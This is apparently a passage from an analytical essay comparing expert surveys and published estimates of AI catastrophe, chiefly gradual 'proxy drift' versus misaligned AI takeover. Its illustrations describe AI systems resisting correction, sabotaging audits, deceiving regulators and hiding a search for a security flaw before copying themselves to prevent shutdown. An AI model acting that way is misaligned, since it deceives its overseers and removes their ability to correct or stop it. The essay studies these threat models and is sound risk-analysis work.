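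Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes a different assumption, that society would tolerate a gradual loss of influence. He argues that gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, contain plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows them down. He expects organized resistance like that of the Luddites, who destroyed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike over AI. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide loss of influence less likely. His "social singularity" is the point at which people's reactions to the *expected* arrival of extremely advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development.

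This is a good reason to doubt any scenario in which nobody fights back, but a weaker reason to expect resistance to succeed. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and the machine-breakers lived in an economy that still needed workers. Kulveit and colleagues consider why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that this kind of leverage disappears. So the critique is strongest for the early years, while strikes can still do harm. Jedlička also allows that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently, and that AI might attempt a takeover whatever the public does.

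If he is right about the conflict, Part 1 should lose some probability, but only some of that should move to safer futures. If people revolt and win, the drift ends. If a government uses AI to crush the revolt, a respondent in 2020 might have chosen war or misuse, and if AI systems crush it on their own initiative, the nearest option is Part 2. The clearest remaining case of Part 1 is a future in which people never fight for control or start too late for the fight to matter.

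## Estimates and reasons that researchers have given in their own words

Unlike survey respondents, researchers who publish their own estimates can choose categories that fit their views, but hardly any two of them choose the same ones. Even the estimates that come closest to separating drift from takeover include no figure for proxy drift alone.

### Christiano's estimates

In 2023 Christiano listed his probabilities for several bad outcomes, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces with diagrams. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. The 46% breaks down like this:

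| Outcome | Probability | Share of the 46% |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% | 33% |
| Those systems don't take over, but smarter AI that they build does | 7% | 15% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% | 20% |
| Humanity messes up in some other way during rapid technological change | 15% | 33% |

Subtracting takeover from the total leaves 24%, which covers more than slow failures such as proxy drift. Of those 24 points, 9 are for mass death from causes like war. His examples for the other 15 are people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments. Proxy drift could produce a permanent dystopia, but a dictator with obedient robots could too. His credence in drift without takeover should therefore be below 24%, and probably below 15%.

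Even this limit depends on what Christiano counts as a takeover. If AI systems ran the world to improve crime statistics and resisted correction, he might well say they had taken over, and the case would belong in the 22%. The ten-year window matters less. It leaves out drift that becomes irreversible in year 30, but Christiano said almost all of his takeover probability fell within the ten years, so he seems to have expected things to be settled quickly.

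He also warned readers not to rely on these numbers. He said they had half a significant figure, and that he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. Only the 15% for takeover by human-built AI had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. The 15% for other ways of messing up is a passing guess about problems outside the focus of his career.

One commenter found it interesting that Christiano rated the danger of people "going crazy" so close to the danger of takeover. Far fewer people work on the first danger, so the commenter thought it might be a great opportunity to reduce risk if anyone could find a workable approach. The reply was that people today probably have less influence over it because it would come later, when people would already have a huge amount of superhuman AI labor to help them. Another commenter, who put the chance of takeover at about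 30%, was more skeptical of catastrophes without a takeover because he thought the world was robust enough that derailing it would take active effort.

In his 2021 interview on AXRP, Christiano instead measured existential risk as the share of humanity's potential that would be lost, and guessed that failing to align AI would make the future 10% or 20% worse. This measure suits proxy drift because a partial loss of influence counts as a partial loss of potential. But it makes the estimate hard to compare with the later ones, since a 20% loss could mean a one-in-five chance of losing all of that potential or a certainty of losing a fifth of it.

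### How optimism changes the share

Christiano gave no probability for either part of *What failure looks like*. He thought it very plausible that training would produce influence-seeking AI by default. He also thought it possible, though less likely, that this would happen almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

In the comments, he said his median expectation was that people would align AI well enough to avoid a catastrophe. Among the cases where they fail, his median was a partial success, in which AI avoids the most overt failures, such as corrupting sensors and killing people, for what would feel like a long time. That sounds much more like Part 1 than Part 2, but he expected a takeover soon afterwards, so most of these cases would not count toward Part 1 in the 2020 survey. He also thought that anyone worried about AI killing everybody should worry about inner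 misalignment, the problem in Part 2.

Christiano suggested that he and Carl Shulman, who expected failures to end in near-total loss of control, might disagree because their general levels of optimism differ. An optimist would find near misses the most realistic kind of failure, while a pessimist would find complete failures more realistic.

In an invented example, humanity's success at alignment is scored from 0 to 100. Scores above 50 avoid catastrophe, scores from 30 to 50 lead to proxy drift, and scores below 30 lead to takeover. Hugo thinks every score from 30 to 100 is equally likely, and Ines thinks every score from 0 to 70 is.

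| | Hugo | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI catastrophe | 29% | 71% |
| Catastrophe from proxy drift | 29% | 29% |
| Takeover | 0% | 43% |
| Proxy drift's share of the catastrophes | 100% | 40% |

Hugo and Ines give proxy drift the same probability, but their conditional shares for it differ by 60 points. Someone can give drift a high share just because they are confident that nothing worse will happen. If many of the 2020 respondents reasoned like this, those with low estimates of the total risk would have tended to give drift a larger share of it.

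Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, also argued against Part 2 in the comments. He said the influence-seeking systems with the most power have the most to lose from a general collapse, so they have reason to police one another. He compared them to world leaders, who could all launch coups on the same day but have no way of coordinating it. Wei Dai, another commenter, answered that something similar had happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination. Ngo thought coordination would be difficult for systems about as powerful as today's companies and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

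Wei Dai added that influence-seekers might also leave humans alone because they expect to end up with most of the universe anyway. He considered this almost as bad. This outcome would involve no coup or cascade of failures, so a survey respondent might have put it under Part 1 even though the systems seek influence the whole time.

### DeepMind's review of the threat models

In November 2022, safety researchers at DeepMind compared ten accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Their *Threat Model Literature Review* sorts the accounts by technical cause and by the path from that cause to catastrophe. One cause is specification gaming, in which a system exploits the gap between the objective it was given and the one its designers intended. Another is goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that worked in training but leads to unintended behavior in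 other situations.

Eight of the ten accounts end with AI seeking power, and Part 1 is one of the two that don't. The reviewers classified it as specification gaming that leads to catastrophe through the interaction of many systems. They noted that Christiano's comments suggest he imagined power-seeking in Part 1 too, but they analyzed a version without it, partly because many people think of the story that way. This is some evidence about what respondents to the 2020 survey had in mind, since any who read Part 1 that way would have pictured tools or obedient agents.

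The reviewers counted it in favor of Part 1 that many AI systems already learn from easily measured feedback, and that the same failure appears in social media outrage and scientific malpractice. Some of the other stories have no such examples. The reviewers also raised two objections to Part 1. They wrote that society's course might not be much worse than under today's shareholders and corrupt officials, and they doubted that people would be unable to fix the problem when no AI was working against them, particularly if AI improved human reasoning.

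The team judged each story by how well it helps researchers choose alignment projects, so its list is not a ranking by probability. Eight of the ten accounts involve power-seeking, but this doesn't make power-seeking 80% likely, because several of the eight are different arguments for much the same outcome. The team did agree on a threat model of its own in a companion post, and that model involved power-seeking and combined both faults. Power-seeking may have appealed to them because their main doubt about Part 1 was why the damage would last, and an AI that resists correction would explain that.

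### Estimates that leave proxy drift out

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith produced one of the best-known numbers in this field, a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. As the DeepMind reviewers summarize it, he multiplied the probabilities of six claims, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works.
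2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave the first claim 65%, so the other five must average about 60% for the product to be 5%. That 5% includes only part of what some people call proxy drift. The fourth claim excludes proxy drift through tools or obedient agents, however much harm it does, because those systems don't seek power. A policing AI that sabotages audits to protect its crime figures could still count.

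Carlsmith considered 5% a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six claims being true, and he would have added another couple of percentage points for that. Those points cover every route he had left out, so we can infer little about drift from them. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The reviewers suggested that the method may produce numbers that are too low, because people seldom give any claim a probability close to 100% even when they should, and multiplying six slightly low probabilities compounds the error.

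Public numbers may also be too low because, as one commenter complained in a discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, cautious writers leave readers anchored to the lowest estimate the writers find reasonable. One example was 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, which in 2017 put the risk of a severe AI catastrophe within a century at 1% to 10%. The commenter believed, partly from private correspondence, that at least 80% of specialists would have said more than 10%. Another example was Christiano's 2019 post, the most famous account of proxy drift. According to the commenter, its original wording had led journalists to conclude that sudden or violent takeover was fairly unlikely. Readers can't check the private correspondence, but if the commenter is right about the post, it made takeover look less likely to outsiders than Christiano thought it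 was.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, also concentrates on AI that works against humans. In 2019 he wrote that he somewhat expected Part 1 of Christiano's post to be solved by default, because people could use increasingly capable AI to improve their own reasoning. When he later nominated the post for an annual review, he singled out Part 2 as the kind of scenario he was trying to avert. Another commenter had doubts about using AI to fix alignment, because a system that is only roughly aligned may pursue the wrong goal when given that task. People could check its solutions, but the commenter argued that if they can check solutions that complicated, supervising AI was never very hard.

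In Shah's own threat model, first published in DeepMind's review, a bad metric can lead to takeover. He compares training to a simple search that changes a program slightly at random, keeps the change if the program scores better, and repeats this an enormous number of times. He expects the result to behave roughly like a planner that predicts the consequences of many plans and picks the one with the highest score on some metric. Such a planner becomes dangerous when the metric differs from what humans want and more resources allow much higher scores.

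In the review's example, the metric is the number of paperclips, and the system considers three plans. Printing gibberish produces none. Ordering paperclips with its designer's money produces a million before the designer notices and switches it off. In the third plan, the system behaves well while secretly searching for a security flaw, then copies itself to other computers and makes shutdown impossible. This produces an astronomical number of paperclips, so the system chooses it. The reviewers cautioned that the third plan is far more complicated than the others, so the system may be less likely to come up with it.

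This suggests that some proxies are more likely to lead to takeover. Profit has no ceiling, so a company's AI can always use more resources. A policing AI that minimizes reported burglaries has less to gain once the reports reach zero, although it might still seek resources to make sure they never start again. Someone who expects most proxies to have a limit like this could reasonably give more weight to drift without takeover.

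### Seventeen interviews

After the 2020 survey, Sam Clarke wished for open questions and interviews, and *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) later used both. McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and, if so, how that would most likely happen. He gave them no list of scenarios that could bias their answers toward an equal split.

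Takeover by misaligned AI was the most common story. Of the 17 people interviewed, seven accepted it to some degree and two explicitly disagreed. McLean warned that the other eight can't be counted on either side, because not every topic came up in every interview. Support could therefore range from 7 to 15 people, or 41% to 88%.

This is consistent with the more even averages of 2020, because counting only each person's top choice exaggerates small leads. If all 17 had held exactly the average view from that survey, with 32% for takeover by influence-seeking AI and 18% for proxy drift, every one of them could have named takeover as the *most likely* way and none would have named drift.

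Adam Gleave, one of those who accepted the takeover story, argued that a takeover doesn't require superhuman intelligence. He asked McLean to imagine a thousand copies of one capable person working constantly, and noted that the team behind the Stuxnet malware probably had no more than 100 people. Alex Turner, one of the two who disagreed, thought language models had turned out to be good at doing what people mean, so the old fear of an AI that takes a request too literally no longer made sense. He thought that if an AI did take over, it would be because a human had asked it to.

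Turner's point also counts against proxy drift, which depends on a gap between what people want and what AI pursues. But his example was a short script that prints a cute message whenever he logs in, and anyone can see at once whether it works. Part 1 is about goals like preventing crime, where training may reward whatever looks good even if the system understands the request perfectly.

Several people described slower or more structural disasters, meaning ones that arise from how society is organized more than from the aims of a single AI:

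- Nora Belrose gave takeover about a 1% chance and was more worried about extreme inequality that becomes permanent, at about 5%. Once AI does every job better, poor people can no longer count on selling their labor.
- Gillian Hadfield feared that AI in banks and courts would not reliably follow social and legal rules. People would stop trusting these institutions, as in a bank run, and might retreat to growing their own food. She thought recovery would be hard because nobody has a recipe for building trust.
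- Daniel Filan imagined an AI economy that is roughly compatible with humans until it no longer makes sense for humans to run anything. They end up in something like a wildlife preserve, perhaps Australia.

None of these scenarios is clearly proxy drift. In Belrose's, some humans may still be firmly in charge. In Hadfield's, the problem is that people abandon the systems, which they can't do in Christiano's. Filan's is closest, but he doesn't say that the AI systems pursue badly chosen measures. So the interviews show real interest in catastrophes without a sudden takeover, but much less in the mechanism in Part 1.

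David Krueger came closest to that mechanism. He thought the underlying problem was that humanity fails to coordinate, as with climate change, and has no agreed way to combine people's preferences or even to find out reliably what they are. He expected that if this continued, it would eventually lead to an out-of-control AI much like the conventional picture of a superintelligence. The 2020 survey would not have counted his scenario under Part 1 because, although it starts with society failing to aim at what people want, it ends in takeover.

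McLean chose his interviewees partly for diversity of opinion, which tends to overrepresent minority views. He approached people at MIRI, who would probably have added support for takeover, but none was available. Everyone he asked already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. This left out scholars who worry about AI and institutions but don't think in terms of existential risk, and who might have favored the structural stories.

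### Whether alignment would be enough

Many of these disagreements depend on whether a slow catastrophe could still happen once each AI system does what its operator wants. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had described such a catastrophe in a story that DeepMind's review placed beside Part 1. In the story, companies automate management and then engineering, because companies that refuse are outcompeted. Soon the automated companies trade mostly with one another. Goods are very cheap, and not even board members can tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need and machines don't.

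In this story, competition pushes toward the same result no matter which job companies automate first or which company starts, so fixing any one system changes little. Commenters objected that if every system were aligned with its operator, failures like this would no longer threaten humanity's existence, because an owner who didn't want to suffocate could tell the company to stop. Critch answered that alignment and cooperation both have to succeed, and that the central problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment.

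Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument in their 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, claiming that humans could lose their influence even if every AI system correctly followed its goals. This is the best reason to expect a slow catastrophe, because it would still apply if the technical problem that most safety researchers work on were solved. It gives less support to Part 1, where AI systems pursue the wrong goals. The best reason to put takeover first is that people and institutions repair a lot of damage when nothing intelligent is trying to stop them, a point that the DeepMind reviewers and the skeptical commenter each touched on.

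It's hard to tell from published arguments how many researchers find either reason convincing, because people who consider a danger important are more likely to write about it. Suppose 10 of 100 researchers give a scenario a 30% share of the risk and the other 90 give it 5%. If half of the first group publish their views but only 3 of the second group do, a reader finds eight estimates that average about 21%, while the average for all 100 researchers is 7.5%. This selection effect can also inflate the share given to takeover, which committed authors have been writing about for longer.

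## What other surveys can say about the proxy story

No survey since 2020 appears to have asked researchers how likely proxy drift is by itself, or to have given gradual disempowerment its own probability. But researchers have answered many other questions about AI catastrophe. Some combine drift with takeover, and one excludes drift because it counts only deaths. Others concern similar dangers, such as people losing their independence to AI.

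### Drift and takeover in one number

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Most were at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute or the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The 44 who replied (38%) estimated how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be drastically less than it could have been, for each of two reasons:

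| Reason for the loss | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity does not do enough technical AI safety research | 20% | 30% |
| AI systems do not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended | 30% | 40% |

Both halves of Christiano's story can count toward the second question. A policing AI that suppresses complaints isn't doing what its operators intended, and neither is an AI that seizes the power grid. So a respondent who answered 30% could have been thinking almost entirely of either takeover or drift.

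Some drift falls outside the question, though. Suppose a company's owners want only profit, and their AI delivers it by deceiving customers and regulators until nobody can control the company. The AI has done what its owners wanted, so the case doesn't count, however bad the result. One respondent pointed out that the wishes of the people deploying AI may conflict with the value of the future, and would have lowered their answer from 56% to 38% if they had read the question literally.

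Respondents also counted slow catastrophes under different questions. One who gave the second question 50% included futures in which AI molds human preferences into something arbitrary and then satisfies them, though the respondent doubted that this was a central example. Such a future is close to proxy drift, with satisfied preferences as the proxy. Another respondent gave the first question 10% and the second 5%, counting a catastrophe like the one in Critch's story of automated companies under the first because a massive research effort might also prevent failures of coordination.

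Bensinger left the word "drastically" vague, which matters more for drift than for takeover. In the discussion afterwards, he said that losing 10% of the galaxies humanity could reach would clearly be an existential catastrophe. Other commenters preferred the philosopher Toby Ord's stricter standard, which requires that very little of humanity's potential remains. Human extinction meets both standards, but a future in which humanity loses 30% of its potential because of badly chosen targets meets only Bensinger's.

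The results depended heavily on who replied. Respondents from MIRI answered the second question with an average of 80%, while those from OpenAI averaged about 21%. Five of the 27 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in 2020. Bensinger warned that knowing his views might also have influenced respondents' answers.

Because of these differences, subtracting one survey's results from another's can't isolate the risk from drift. Respondents in 2020 gave an average of 23% to AI catastrophes of every kind, and about half of that risk went to the three stories about misaligned AI, which suggests roughly 11% for those stories. Bensinger's second question covers much the same risks, but the average answer was 40%, or 28% without MIRI staff and people who named no employer. The gap between these two surveys of similar people, taken nine months apart, is far larger than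 the few percentage points that the 2020 answers suggest for drift.

Bensinger ran the survey partly to check his 2017 guess that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at five leading organizations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim close to his first question. Of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who replied from those organizations, 11 (58%) gave an answer above 10%. He suspected that the field had changed since 2017 but also took the result as some evidence against his original guess. If someone who works in the field can misjudge his colleagues this much on a simple question, casual impressions of how seriously they take proxy drift deserve little trust.

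### What people mean by disempowerment

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in the field, asked upcoming attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 respondents who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

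Permanent disempowerment is a good description of how Part 1 ends, so someone who believed in proxy drift could count it in full. But the word also fits a takeover that leaves people alive, and several respondents explained that they understood it in their own way:

- One did not count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone.
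- Another required that humanity lose control and that few or none of its values survive. This left out futures in which people deliberately hand over to AI successors that share many of those values.
- A third put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, but thought disempowerment might not make the future bad.
- A fourth found the term hard to define, and asked how far most people control what they spend their time on even today.

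All three respondents could expect a world in which police forces and ministries optimize crime reports and approval ratings, everyone is rich, and nobody can change the systems, and still give different answers. The first would have to decide whether an approval rating transmits considered human preferences. The second would ask how many human values survive, and might conclude that quite a few do. The third might count this world as disempowerment but not as a catastrophe.

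The third comment is still useful evidence that at least some researchers give substantial weight to humanity losing control without dying out. If that person's total was near the median of 25%, more than half of it was for futures in which humanity survives. But the person didn't say how they expected control to be lost. A bloodless takeover, like the one in which generals issue an order and nothing happens, would fit the comment as well as drift does.

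Another respondent thought competition would lead companies and countries to build superintelligence that humans could not keep under control. This resembles the cases described by Christiano, and by Kulveit and colleagues, in which competition prevents anyone from stopping. But the respondent expected humans to lose control because the AI would be far more capable than they are, which is also the usual argument for takeover.

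In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed a much broader group of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, most of whom do not specialize in safety. It asked them about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The word "similarly" makes this question stricter than the Summit's, because someone might regard a comfortable world without human control as permanent disempowerment but not as severe as extinction.

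One version of the question specified that the cause was humans' inability to control advanced AI, which is the condition that proxy drift and takeover share. Its median answer was 10%, while the version that allowed any cause had a median of 5%. Losing control is only one way for AI to ruin the future, so the narrower question should have had the lower median. But different people answered each version, and naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Subtracting the 10% from the 5% can't show how much risk remains when humans keep control, because the result would be negative.

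### What researchers want to work on

The Summit's organizers also asked whether people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to various problems. The scale ran from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

| Area | Average |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state | +0.78 |
| Better futures, meaning work to make the long-term future go well | +0.51 |
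| Misaligned AI takeover | −0.14 |

Forty-three of the 59 respondents wanted more work on people seizing power with the help of AI, while the average respondent wanted slightly less on AI seizing power for itself. At first sight, this looks like a loss of confidence in the standard story of misaligned takeover. If researchers were losing confidence in it, it might make sense to assign proxy drift a larger share of the remaining risk.

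But these scores measure priorities, which depend on more than likelihood. Suppose a respondent gives misaligned takeover a 20% chance and human takeover a 5% chance, but knows of 1,000 people working on the first problem and 20 working on the second. She asks for more work on human takeover because it is more neglected, even though she considers it less likely. One respondent to the survey wrote that their answers focused on which problems seemed most neglected. Another wanted more work on human takeover partly because politicians and the public might find it easier to understand.

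A commenter suggested that respondents had also understood the question in two ways. Some may have imagined a growing budget and asked for more of nearly everything, while others may have imagined a fixed budget, where supporting anything new meant taking money from something else. In that case, misaligned takeover would be an obvious place to cut if it already had the most money.

Respondents' views on takeover work also varied with when they expected advanced AI, which the average of −0.14 doesn't show. The survey asked when AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2033. Respondents who expected this by 2032 leaned toward more work on misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned substantially toward less. The two groups might still consider takeover equally likely if the second group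 thinks there is time to deal with it later. Respondents with earlier dates also tended to give higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timing accounts for about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

One critic also objected that the organizers invited people partly because they shared a particular set of views, recommended memos promoting work on AI-enabled human takeover, polled the guests, and then presented the result as agreement among the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organizer accepted that the event drew on a certain community but thought the memos mattered less than the critic suggested, since attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent and many people had probably answered the poll before reading any of them.

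Another commenter listed groups with a different outlook, including MIRI, whose staff tend to give takeover a very high probability, and a loose group of researchers who study interactions among many AI systems and human institutions. One would expect to find support for slow, structural catastrophes in the second group. If the Summit had too few people from both groups, it could have understated support for both stories, so the effect on the balance between them is unclear. The commenter did not know exactly who was invited, and expected the mix of views to be neither great nor terrible.

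The objection about memos applies more to the priorities than to the risk estimate, since the memos argued for shifting effort toward the risk of human takeover. The larger problem with the 25% estimate is that almost everyone who attends a summit on existential security already believes the risk is serious. People who expect advanced AI to arrive very late, or who worry mainly about its present harms, are unlikely to attend.

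### When only deaths count

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey in which drift barely appears. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) and members of the public estimated the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI. An event counted as a global catastrophe only if more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period died by its end.

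The median expert gave these estimates:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the mildest form of Part 1, people become rich and live long lives but can't change anything, so such a future adds nothing to these numbers. Even a deadly form of drift could stay below the threshold. If AI-run companies slowly poisoned the water, killing an extra 1% of humanity every year, the poison would kill about 5% in any five years, which is too few to count. After 70 years, it would have killed half of the original population.

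The threshold also excludes takeovers in which relatively few people die. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that an AI takeover would on average kill about half of the people alive and have about a 25% chance of causing extinction, which leaves room for such takeovers. The experts' 10% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of takeover with drift removed.

This 10% and the 25% from the Summit come from different groups, so the 15-point difference is not a reliable estimate of how likely people are to lose control without mass death. The 10% also assumes rapid progress by 2030, while the Summit's respondents were free to expect any speed. And the difference between two medians need not match any individual's opinion. A better estimate would require asking the same people for both probabilities, which neither survey did.

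Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. Christiano found a slow transition less frightening for much the same reason. If people need time to repair bad targets, rapid progress should make drift more dangerous too, though the survey gives no evidence that the risk from drift would also rise fivefold.

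Another of their reasons applies less well to drift. Some forecasters thought smaller disasters would frighten governments into protective measures before any single catastrophe could kill 10% of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Experts most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. People can see and investigate such events. In Part 1, by contrast, the crime figures improve and citizens say they feel safe, so there may never be a disaster that prompts governments to act.

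The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that, assuming rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two thirds of the risk of global catastrophe this century to AI. Like the 18% for proxy drift, this is a conditional share, but it compares AI with other causes, such as nuclear war or natural pandemics, rather than dividing the AI risk among different stories. Some experts gave AI a high share because they thought it was becoming involved in every route to catastrophe. Others considered the non-AI routes substantial dangers in themselves. Respondents in 2020 had similar difficulty deciding which wars were "due to AI".

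One question on the panel did concern a loss of influence without mass death. Experts estimated how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index would rate as authoritarian in 2040. It already rates China and Russia that way. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would join them. In that case ordinary people would lose power mainly to human rulers. The index is also a measurable stand-in for what people care about, and a democracy undergoing proxy drift might not lose points on it, since it could still hold elections and have legislators whose AI makes them look responsive.

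### Ratings of similar dangers

In another part of its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers to rate how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. In one, AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce the role of humans in making decisions. This could describe Part 1, but a respondent could just as easily read it as a takeover. In another, near-full automation of labor leaves most people economically powerless. That outcome is central to gradual disempowerment and doesn't require a badly chosen target.

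Respondents expressed substantial or extreme concern about the spread of false information more often than about any other scenario, at 86%. That doesn't mean researchers considered it the most likely route to an existential catastrophe, because a rating of concern combines probability with severity, and the two can't be separated without more information. Fake videos already exist, so a respondent could be certain of the problem and moderately worried about its effects. Another respondent could give the same rating to a lasting loss of human control that they thought unlikely but terrible.

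In a later study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did ask for probabilities. They surveyed 272 experts who had worked on AI risk for at least two years or published several substantial works about it. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

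For each risk they felt qualified to judge, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once on the assumption that governments and organizations would take no new measures against AI risks, and once on the assumption that they would take practical, cost-effective ones. Two of the 24 risks are close to proxy drift:

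- *AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values.* Systems act against the goals of their designers or users, for example by exploiting flaws in their reward or by seeking power. The average probability of catastrophe was about 17% without new measures and 9% with them.
- *Loss of human agency and autonomy.* People delegate key decisions to AI, or AI makes decisions that reduce human control, so people may feel powerless or lose mental abilities. With new measures, its average was between 5% and 10%, since no risk fell below 5% and this was not one of the five that stayed above 10%.

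With new measures, the two risks are at most about four points apart. The averages for drift and the individual takeover stories were also close in the 2020 survey. Part of the similarity may again come from the answer format, because an equal split over five levels of harm would give catastrophe 20% for every risk.

The estimate of 17% within five years is far higher than the 2020 median of 5% for any AI-caused existential catastrophe within 50 years. Most of the difference probably comes from what counted as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to areas such as democracy and privacy. One of their Delphi experts converted the financial threshold into $20 billion a year and thought that AI-assisted scams had already passed it. Humanity could recover from losses like these, so they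 are not existential catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute set a much higher threshold, the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, or over 800 million people.

The five-year limit creates the opposite problem for drift, because drift is gradual. Christiano guesses that the transition would take three to thirty years, so an expert who fully believed his story could still expect almost none of the lasting damage by 2030 and give it a probability close to zero.

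It is also unclear where the experts would have put proxy drift, because in their written reasons they placed parts of it under different headings. Under AI pursuing its own goals, one expert expected many narrow systems, each built to maximize something like profit or user engagement, to cause many smaller harms. That is very close to the beginning of Part 1. Under loss of agency, another imagined millions of AI agents producing patterns nobody intended, in a system people depended on too much to switch off. A third rated the same risk by considering people who had become emotionally dependent on chatbots and killed themselves, which is a different problem from a civilization that can't change course.

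One expert came close to estimating gradual disempowerment separately. The expert put the chance of catastrophe from loss of agency at 10% without new measures and 5% with them, citing gradual disempowerment and the risk that present values become permanently fixed. This is one anonymous person's opinion about the next five years, with a low threshold for catastrophe. It is not directly comparable to the 18% from 2020, which was a share of existential catastrophes at any time.

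The study may have underrated slow dangers in general. Saeri and colleagues caution that experts might find it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching the highest level of harm than a gradual change in society doing so. This could explain why overreliance on AI ranked 8th out of 24 when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but only 20th by expected severity. However, the two rankings came from partly different groups, because everyone could choose any risk as a top concern, while only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity.

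The ratings with and without new measures are more interesting than the totals for deciding how to prevent drift. Saeri and colleagues argue that some risks remained high even with practical measures because they come from the structure of markets and politics. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, adds that safeguards on AI models alone may not solve such problems, which might also require competition policy and labor protections. Kulveit and colleagues argue similarly about gradual disempowerment.

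The experts' own numbers support this only in part:

| Risk | Without new measures | With new measures |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition to build and deploy AI quickly | about 17% | 7% |

Concentration of power fell somewhat less than misaligned AI, as the argument predicts. But competition fell the most, even though it is also a structural problem and one of the main reasons people might fail to stop proxy drift. These experts apparently thought practical measures could reduce it a lot. One wrote that developers could ease the race with a little coordination, for example by forming a jointly owned insurance company and using it to police one another. That expert was less sure about competition between countries, which plays a large part in Christiano's account.
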